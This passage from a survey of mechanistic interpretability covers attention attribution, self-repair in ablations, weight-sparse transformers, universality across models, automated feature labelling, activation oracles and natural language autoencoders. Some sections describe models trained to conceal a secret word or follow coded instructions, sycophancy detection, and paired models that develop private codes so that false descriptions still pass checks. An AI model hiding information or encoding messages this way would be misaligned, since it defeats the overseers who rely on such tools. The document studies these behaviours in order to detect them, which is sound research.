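*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled part of this gap four months later. A head computes its attention to an earlier word by comparing the activations at that word with those at the current one. If the activations at both positions are sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, and researchers can list the pairs that contribute most. In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers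 removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the calculation at "Sally", Claude suggested common names for aunts instead.

The same method explained Claude's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Certain heads attended to the option that activated "correct answer" features, and moving those features to a wrong option changed Claude's choice. But a head's attention to one word also depends on its scores for all the others, and the method does not automatically identify which of the others matter. To include attention, Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoder with SAEs, so the links through MLPs are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt studied.

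Other researchers have traced circuits in a different type of model or with different units. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied attribution graphs to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that handles images and text, and relied on human experts to derive the final circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons can give as sparse a description as SAE features, and traced circuits without training a replacement. This avoids the error a replacement would introduce, but the neurons still need labels.

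### Why ablations mislead

Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name only when the regular name movers are removed, or ablated. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. For example, one head might raise the score for "Mary" by 3 while its backup normally adds nothing. If ablating the first head makes the backup add 2, the score falls by only 1, and the researcher underestimates the first head's normal contribution by two-thirds. Ablating the backup alone has no effect, so it looks irrelevant. To find every such pair among the model's 144 heads, a researcher would have to test 10,296 combinations, and testing every group of three would take nearly half a million.

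Kamath and colleagues found the same problem in Claude. To change the answer in the Aunt Sally example, they had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of the heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads so that none could compensate, they needed fewer than half as many.

Heads that work against the right answer also make circuits harder to explain. In GPT-2 Small, ablating one of them makes the model more confident in "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the penalty for confident mistakes during training. Lindsey and colleagues often saw something similar in the last layers of Claude, including a feature that makes "Austin" less likely when "Austin" is the probable next word. A circuit without such parts may do the task better than the model, and someone judging it only by its score would not notice the omission. A commenter on Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for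 Interpretability* once hoped informal arguments could make a person's explanation of a model reasonably reliable, but now thinks self-repair and opposing heads make that hard in practice.

Results also depend on what the researcher puts in place of a missing activation:

| Replacement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Zero | Later parts may rely on the activation's usual level, so the model can break for unrelated reasons |
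| The average over similar sentences | The average still contains whatever those sentences have in common |
| The average over all kinds of text | The model loses normal variation that it may depend on |
| The value from a matching sentence | The test misses every part whose activation is the same in both sentences |
| Random values from all kinds of text | Few circuits pass |

Comparing matching sentences can miss a significant part of a circuit. Suppose a program creates a variable called "current", and a model has to remember whether it holds text or a set of items. A researcher might compare two programs that differ only in what "current" holds. Part of the circuit tracks the variable's name, but the name is the same in both programs, so swapping activations between them never reveals that part.

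### Training a model to have simple circuits

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these difficulties by changing how the model is trained. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained small transformers to write Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which limits how much the model can spread one concept over many neurons.

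The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. They pruned the model for each task by training a set of on-off switches, one for each neuron and each channel through which a layer reads or writes information. Training favoured settings that kept the model accurate with as few parts as possible switched on. The researchers fixed each switched-off part at its average value over all the training text. They usually stopped pruning at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

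Circuits from a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same loss from an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code about equally well. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which raises the score of the matching closing mark. Gao points out that the GPT-2 circuit has more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each, while the sparse models can produce behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

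Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. In a simplified version, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, which indicates a list inside another list, while one gives 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and found it in the complete sparse model, as well as in dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence for the circuit than a high score on the original task because they confirm a new prediction.

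These are the clearest results, but the researchers interpreted circuits for three tasks by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In the bracket task, the main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some parts the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. The researchers would probably have struggled to find the circuit without examples of the task. Some parts had several meanings, particularly in harder tasks, and the circuits did not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

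### What sparse models cost

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't fit that design. Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce the gap, but argue that even specialised hardware could not close it.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey still describes this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million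 parameters that predict steps in formal mathematical proofs. Even the sparsest of them, with 90 percent of its weights set to zero, had about 42 million nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues conclude that their method will not produce or fully explain the most advanced models. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit efforts to understand networks fully.

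### Are the small circuits real?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked understandable. But several tests suggested that pruning can create a mechanism that the original model doesn't use.

One task was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that predicted these words with more than 95 percent accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned such a rule. The circuit for the original task needed about 10 parts, so a larger circuit was some warning that the model had not learned the rule, but 30 parts would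 still look impressively small.

Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In all the sentences Drori used for pruning, the two people were opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the opposite sex to the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. Many of the resulting circuits used this rule and failed when both people were the same sex. The original model was right on 81 percent of those sentences, so it must have used a different rule. This is a practical example of the earlier problem that several explanations can pass the same test.

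Some parts changed their meaning. One was active for male names in the full model but for female names after pruning removed the parts around it. A commenter who had seen similar effects suggests that this happens because a program free to remove any set of parts can choose parts whose effects cancel out to produce the right answer. The commenter recommends a test like the one Bushnaq and colleagues use on pieces of weights, which searches for the combination of supposedly irrelevant parts whose removal does the most damage.

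Drori's results are less damaging to OpenAI's circuits than they first appear. Drori replaced missing activations with zero, which gave smaller circuits, but later thought that using averages might have been more faithful. With averages, however, even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 100 parts. OpenAI used averages, checked its three main circuits by hand, and confirmed the bracket error in the complete model. The other 17 circuits have less support. Drori attributes the problem to pruning and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea.

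*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights, which avoids relying on one task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. It also claims this for a large fraction of all the weights, but that figure includes the zeros, which need no explanation.

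### From sparse models to ordinary ones

One objection is that nobody uses these sparse models, and explaining a network trained to be simple may reveal nothing about networks trained without that constraint. Gao accepts that this makes the comparison with the GPT-2 circuit harder but doesn't think it makes it worthless, and guesses that researchers can extend the method to existing models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes the need to train new models as a drawback that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

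The OpenAI paper has one preliminary answer, called bridges. The researchers train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translator between the two at every layer. They can then run the first few layers of one model, translate the activations, and finish the calculation in the other. Training rewards the pair for making good predictions whichever model goes first, which pushes the sparse model to compute similar things to the dense model at the same depth.

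In one test, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model text beginning with a double quotation mark. They found the channel in the sparse model that records the type of mark, changed it to indicate a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests suggest that the two models hold corresponding information, but they don't establish that the dense model processes it with the same circuit.

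Gao and colleagues propose building bridges to an advanced model for only a narrow range of important inputs, such as those that might lead it to deceive someone. This would take less work than covering everything the model does, but the chosen inputs might not include the ones on which the model behaves badly.

Researchers can also make an existing model sparser after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this to a model's attention. In one example, five attention heads then accounted for 80 percent of the influence between features, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. But the benefit may not extend to every form of sparsity. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed weights from trained image-recognition transformers and found that the circuits for recognising each kind of object had far fewer weights but just as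 many parts. The circuits had fewer weights only because Zhang had removed weights throughout the network.

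## Whether explanations carry over to other inputs and other networks

Almost every circuit described so far comes from a single model and a narrow set of prompts. If other networks learn the same mechanisms, researchers can study small, open models and apply the results to large ones instead of starting again with each new model. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues point out that if the hypothesis is false, researchers should shift their effort from small models to automated methods that work directly on large ones. An explanation can also fail within a single model when the inputs change.

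### A neuron with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched more than 600,000 sentences from four sources for those that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to accounts of events that began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking out objects, such as a business card from a pocket.

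Many other neurons behaved similarly. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets containing the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 percent of random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions in the activations, which mix all the neurons together, produced patterns just as often as single neurons did.

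Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, with each source in its own region. Whatever direction a researcher picks, the sentences furthest along it within one source tend to be neighbours, so they resemble one another even if the direction doesn't represent what they have in common. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps and those in Egypt are on the coast, but "north" doesn't mean mountains or coast.

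Within a single source, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only about 1.6 percent of pairs showed the same trend in all four sources, but that is far more than chance would produce. Another check is to look at a neuron's effect on the output, as Shone and Dunlap did.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

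In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, picks the letter A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice test once it has identified the right answer. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small. It chose the right letter 68 percent of the time on a standard test, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing.

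The researchers found 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that supplied 80 percent of the direct support for the right letter. When they patched in the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. Some of these heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. To find that letter, a head compares a list of numbers at the end of the prompt with a list at each of the four letters. Lieberum and colleagues could reduce each list to three numbers without harming the heads' performance. They guessed that the three numbers represent a general idea, "the nth item in a list", and tested the guess by changing the prompts:

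| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the answers, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, as labels | The simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and the letters A to D themselves. Lieberum and colleagues thought this would make the heads' behavior hard to predict on an unusual set of labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

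Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers, cite the BERT and Chinchilla studies as evidence that researchers who announce the role of a neuron or circuit usually find exceptions later. They add that the Chinchilla analysis took months and that the explanation weakened after a slight change of format. That is a little harsh, because the explanation survived several slight changes and weakened when the labels changed. The test with numbers is also weak evidence, because Chinchilla could hardly do the task with numbers. Still, a researcher who had tested only ordinary questions would have thought the explanation more general than it was.

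### Circuits on changed prompts

The circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" also depends on the wording. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, according to whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the other name. But different circuits may still work the same way, and the study did not test whether circuits from one group work on the other group's prompts.

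*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that kind of test on a simpler task. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the sixth word. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. For each of four frequency levels, and for a mixture, they extracted a circuit three times from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

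In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for equally common words shared only 38.5 percent of their combined connections, and two circuits for words of different frequency shared 36.6 percent. But the circuits worked well on each other's words. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were 92 to 97 percent accurate on common ones, and circuits for common words were 72 to 92 percent accurate on rarer ones. The connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Comparing only the connections could therefore have wrongly suggested that the largest model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

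Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable circuits, partly by chance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. They also found that a common, more lenient way of testing circuits hides the problem. It keeps every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, which raised some circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

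Here, one mechanism had looked like many circuits, while the BERT researchers found several patterns that had looked like one meaning. In both cases, researchers discovered the mistake only when they tried the explanation on other inputs. But copying is an unusually simple task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that other explanations transfer less well. In a 2024 study, the circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" failed systematically on some ordinary inputs. In a 2025 study, models produced similar-looking repetition through different internal computations.

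### Networks with different random starts

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two claims about networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Strong universality is the claim that these networks learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that they follow the same principles, but that each network implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

Chughtai and colleagues tested both strong and weak universality on the networks that combine rearrangements of objects. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement of five objects as a matrix in several standard ways. The simplest uses a single number, which is 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Others use matrices with four, five or six rows. In 50 training runs, networks most often learned two kinds of matrix, typically the single number and one of the four-row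 kinds. Some learned other kinds or more than two, and none learned the six-row kind. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence against strong universality, but they found support for the weak version because every network they examined appeared to multiply matrices.

Later work casts some doubt on even the weak version. The explanation that replaced the one based on matrix multiplication also does not fit every network, and networks that do modular addition may use either the clock or the pizza method.

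Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used 100 million tokens of text to compare every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear meanings and belonged to a few families. Some turn off attention heads, some change the confidence of the model's next-word predictions, and some raise or lower the scores of a particular set of words.

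This share may understate how much the models have in common. If a feature has its own neuron in one model but is spread over several in another, the comparison will miss it. Comparing dictionaries of features might avoid this problem, but even dictionaries trained on the same model differ, so a mismatch between two models would be hard to interpret. The universal neurons may also matter disproportionately. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they appear early in training and tend to remain universal. Ablating them changed the models' predictions, while ablating all the other neurons had very little effect.

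### Circuits during training and in larger models

Companies often continue to train a model after releasing it, which could make an explanation out of date. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the researchers had up to 154 saved versions of it.

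Individual attention heads often changed function during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying the right name after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as days of the week, lost that function late in training just as a third head gained it. The model's performance hardly changed.

Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the steps of the "Mary" and "John" circuit also changed. For each step, they measured how much of the effect passed through the expected types of head. This share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last step. It stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed and was also high in larger models. The steps therefore transferred much better than the list of heads, although a substantial part of the effect sometimes passed through heads outside the explanation.

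The models also differed from one another. The model with 160 million parameters did not use heads that detect duplicate names directly, while the larger ones did. In GPT-2 Small, heads that suppress repeated predictions lower the score of the right name, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong one. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied only one family of models, and that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

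### What a finding can generalise over

A claim that two networks have "the same circuit" can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows an approach from neuroscience, where researchers match cell types across animals by their function, connections and development. Trott lists five ways parts of two networks may correspond, and uses induction heads as a promising example.

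Induction heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces someone called "Zorva Quill" and later mentions "Zorva" again. An earlier head, which attends to the previous word, has stored at "Quill" the information that "Zorva" came before it. When "Zorva" reappears, the induction head uses this information to attend to "Quill" and raises its score as the next word. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

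| Kind of correspondence | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|
| Function | Heads that do this job appear in models of many sizes |
| Timing | They form at similar points in training, after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens |
| Relations to other parts | They depend on a head that attends to the previous word |
| Position | They tend to appear at similar relative depths, but not in the same numbered place |
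| Arrangement of the weights | Trott cites none |

Trott suggests that induction heads recur because their function is useful for the task every language model trains on. Text is full of repeated names and phrases, and the function involves tokens, not ideas that people brought to the analysis. By this reasoning, the Chinchilla heads should transfer less well, because their function is much more specialised, and Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions are rare in training text.

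Researchers know more about how widely induction heads recur across models than about how much of the models' behavior they explain. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that these heads form just as models suddenly improve at using earlier text to predict later text. It proposed that they might be the main source of this ability in transformers of any size, but described its evidence as preliminary and indirect. Trott notes that researchers still disagree about their role.

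Trott also tested the simpler heads that attend to the previous word, using nine random starts for each of four sizes of Pythia. In almost every run, these heads emerged after about 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Across all sizes and stages of training, a single curve accounted for 95 percent of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous word. The heads' positions were less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Findings about when these heads form should therefore generalise, but findings about where they form should do so only loosely.

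This is close to the easiest possible test, because all the models had the same basic design and training data. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' predictions depend on those heads. Researchers can use Trott's theory to state what a finding should generalise over, but not yet to predict which mechanisms a new model will have.

### Other architectures and shared representations

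Some language models, such as Mamba, have no attention heads. Mamba processes text in order and updates a hidden state of fixed size. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes how a Mamba model with 370 million parameters completes the sentences about Mary and John. The model shifts information about each name one position forward and does the key operations in its 39th layer. An explanation in terms of attention heads can't transfer to this model, but a more abstract one, such as "rule out the name that appears twice", might.

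Networks with different designs may represent the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues (2024), as reported by Simon and colleagues, found that the better language models performed, the more their representations resembled those of image models. Huh and colleagues suggested that networks converge on a shared representation as they improve, because their data reflects the same world.

To compare networks whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, researchers usually give both networks matching inputs and check whether they treat the same inputs as similar. The result can depend on the measure they use. Suppose one network arranges its inputs in a line, with animals first, then vehicles, then fruit, while another puts fruit in the middle. The networks agree if the researcher checks only each item's nearest neighbours, since cats are next to dogs in both, but they disagree if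 the researcher compares all the distances. Gröger and colleagues found in a 2026 study that the apparent convergence between networks depends crucially on the measure. Simon and colleagues, who cite that study, list the choice of measure and the range of networks over which convergence holds as open problems.

Networks with similar representations may still use different mechanisms. The clock and pizza networks both place numbers around circles, but they add them differently. If networks converged on similar representations, a list of features would carry over from one to another more easily than an account of how a network uses them.

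### Laws about how mechanisms form

Even if trained networks vary too much for general laws about their parts to hold, there may be general laws about how training produces those parts. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training could do for interpretability what evolution does for biology, by explaining why certain structures appear. They present this theory as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers would continue to discover the structures that need explaining.

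A theory of this kind already has one practical success. Theorists worked out how the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights, should vary with a network's width. Engineers can now tune the learning rate on a small model and use the result to train a much larger one. But this success concerns training as a whole, not any particular mechanism.

The main evidence that mechanisms carry over between networks is that certain attention heads form at regular times in training. Tigges and colleagues link this timing to a theory that models first learn the skills their training text requires most often. The theory would explain why Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text, developed the same types of head at similar times, but Tigges and colleagues did not use it to predict the timing in advance. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent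 Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports a similar regularity in models' outward behaviour.

A successful prediction would be much stronger evidence. Researchers could choose two text datasets that differ in how often phrases repeat, calculate when induction heads should form with each, and only then train the networks. If the calculation also worked for architectures not used to develop the theory, that would be good evidence for a general law. The theory would merely describe past results if researchers had to adjust it for each new case. Simon and colleagues apply a similar standard to the formulas that relate a model's error to its size. Several theories explain the general shape of these formulas, but none can reliably predict their exact exponents for realistic networks.

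In the networks that combine rearrangements, chance partly determines which matrices a network learns, so a law might predict only how often each kind appears. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn smaller matrices more often but found only a rough tendency to do so. Of the two four-row kinds, the networks more often learned the one that performs worse for a given overall size of weights. A theory that explained these proportions, and then correctly predicted those for an untried task, would support the idea that the general laws concern training.

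## Using AI systems to produce and check explanations

If mechanisms vary from one network to the next, researchers will have to explain each new model separately, and even a single circuit can take months of work. AI systems could do far more of this work than people can. But a language model asked for an explanation will usually give a plausible one, whether or not a true one exists, so its work helps only if someone can tell the true explanations from the plausible but false ones.

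### Automated labelling

Researchers first automated the job of describing what a single neuron or feature responds to. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A program collects passages that strongly activate the feature.
2. A language model reads them and writes a short label, such as "places in France".
3. Another model, which sees only the label and some new passages, predicts how active the feature will be on each word.
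4. A program scores the label by how well the predictions match the real activations.

Suppose the feature's real activations on "We flew to Lyon and ate crêpes" are 8 for "Lyon", 6 for "crêpes" and 0 for every other word. The second model, given the label "places in France", predicts 10 for "Lyon" and 0 for the rest. The correlation between the real and predicted activations is 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. Given the label "French places and food", the model might predict 10 for "Lyon" and 8 for "crêpes", which would raise the correlation to almost 1.

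In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL. Most labels scored poorly, and just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Recent scores for SAE features are much higher, such as the 0.90 that Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026, but they come from a different scoring method and are not directly comparable.

A high score means that the label predicts where a feature is active. The model may still not use the feature in the way the label suggests, and the feature may not reflect anything the model learned, since features from untrained networks can score about as well. The score also depends on the test passages. A label for one of the BERT neurons could score perfectly on passages from Quora and still fail on passages from Wikipedia.

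### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain language about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one in *Activation Oracles* by training a copy of the model they want to study. They put placeholder symbols in the copy's prompt, add the activations under study to the copy's own activations at those positions, and ask a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

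Their training data contained about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it should adopt
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it is true
- requests to guess up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations

The third kind needs no human labels, so researchers can produce unlimited amounts of it. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one advanced chip.

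The main tests used models that concealed information. In one, other researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a test with secret coded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracle's training had included no activations from models trained in this way, so it had learned something more general than its training tasks.

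*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes oracles as part of "scalable, end-to-end interpretability", an approach Jacob Steinhardt proposed in December 2025. Researchers using this approach train models to translate a network's internals into natural language, and hope that these translators will improve as language models do.

### Plausible answers that are false

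Oracles did much worse on ordinary models. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested an oracle on a model that was solving reasoning problems, and 49 percent of the oracle's answers were too vague to be informative. Other answers were specific but wrong. When the model was calculating how many ways plates can be arranged in a circle, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". During a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer mentioned eggs laid by two hens.

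Even a correct answer from an oracle may not reflect the model's deeper reasoning. An oracle learns to recover nearby words from activations, so it can reconstruct part of the text and infer the rest, as any language model could. Jakkli and colleagues tested for this with pairs of problems in which one problem lacked necessary information. They inserted identical phrases, such as "That means we only need to", into the model's reasoning on both problems and gave the oracle the activations on those phrases. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer for both problems when asked whether information was missing. This suggests that it relied mainly on the words, although the test assumes that activations on such neutral phrases reflect the missing information.

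Bauer and colleagues attribute one of the reported failures, on detecting sycophancy (answering to please the user), largely to how it was scored. Oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a similar task, the original oracle was right only half the time, but in 83 percent of comparisons it leaned more towards "Yes" for a sycophantic answer than for another one. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also made such comparisons and got only 55 to 60 percent.

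Bauer and colleagues then trained better oracles. The most useful change was a new set of questions, which they produced by having Claude split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that could not be answered from the text of the first part but might be answered from its activations. The new oracles' answers were less vague and contained less invented detail, but they still often included false claims.

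Asking the same question several times and keeping only consistent answers also improves accuracy. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 47 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94 percent of the accepted answers were right, but this meant discarding the results for 81 percent of the items. But an oracle can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. When Jakkli and colleagues asked what number a model was about to produce, the oracle repeatedly answered "10", including when the true answers were 138 and −8,369.

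### Turning explanations back into activations

Researchers rarely know what an activation contains, so they have few true answers for training an oracle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't need them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like an SAE with text in place of a dictionary. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and another, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Both start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers first train them on summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. The trained NLAs recovered 60 to 80 percent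 of the activations' variance.

The descriptions can lead to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they later found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the prompt's original language.

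But many of the details in the NLAs' descriptions are wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the NLAs' claims. This range may somewhat overstate the errors, because a correct claim about the model's prediction of what came next could count as unsupported. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA gave three different real names, all wrong. The descriptions were still useful, since a separate language model that read only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 97 percent of the time.

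False details survive because the training reward doesn't depend on them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly, just as "the man with the champagne" can pick out the right party guest even if his glass contains sparkling water. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims in an NLA's descriptions with false alternatives, one at a time, and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses many real effects. Dingeto also found that the activations mostly contained the gist of a text and not its details, which suggests that the verbaliser was making up the details.

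Dingeto also found private codes in small artificial models. For example, a verbaliser might write "red" whenever an activation represents blue, and its reconstructor might learn to translate "red" back into blue. The reconstruction would then be perfect even though the description was false. Replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately exposed these codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in their own NLAs, which reconstructed activations nearly as well from paraphrases or French translations of the descriptions.

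Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made claims more accurate by rewarding true ones and penalising false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

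Their study also has some of the best evidence that NLAs do more than recover nearby words. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a passage was written, a blogger's age, and a writer's native language. The model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, for almost every phrasing of the question. The descriptions seem to bring out information that the model has but can't report when asked, although the verbaliser may have inferred some of it.

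Knowing what an activation contains doesn't show how the model uses it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether activation-reading tools help predict which changes to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone. NLA descriptions contained a causal claim for only 0.6 percent of the causes that turned out to be real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise say that NLAs can't reveal the algorithms a model implements.

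### Agents that explain circuits

An AI system has to run experiments to explain an algorithm. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. In one transformer, an MLP detects the letter x and an attention head calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. The agent received the circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each component, it made observations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test the proposal by ablation or patching. If the test failed, it could try again up to three times.

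| Model running the agent | Correct type of role | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
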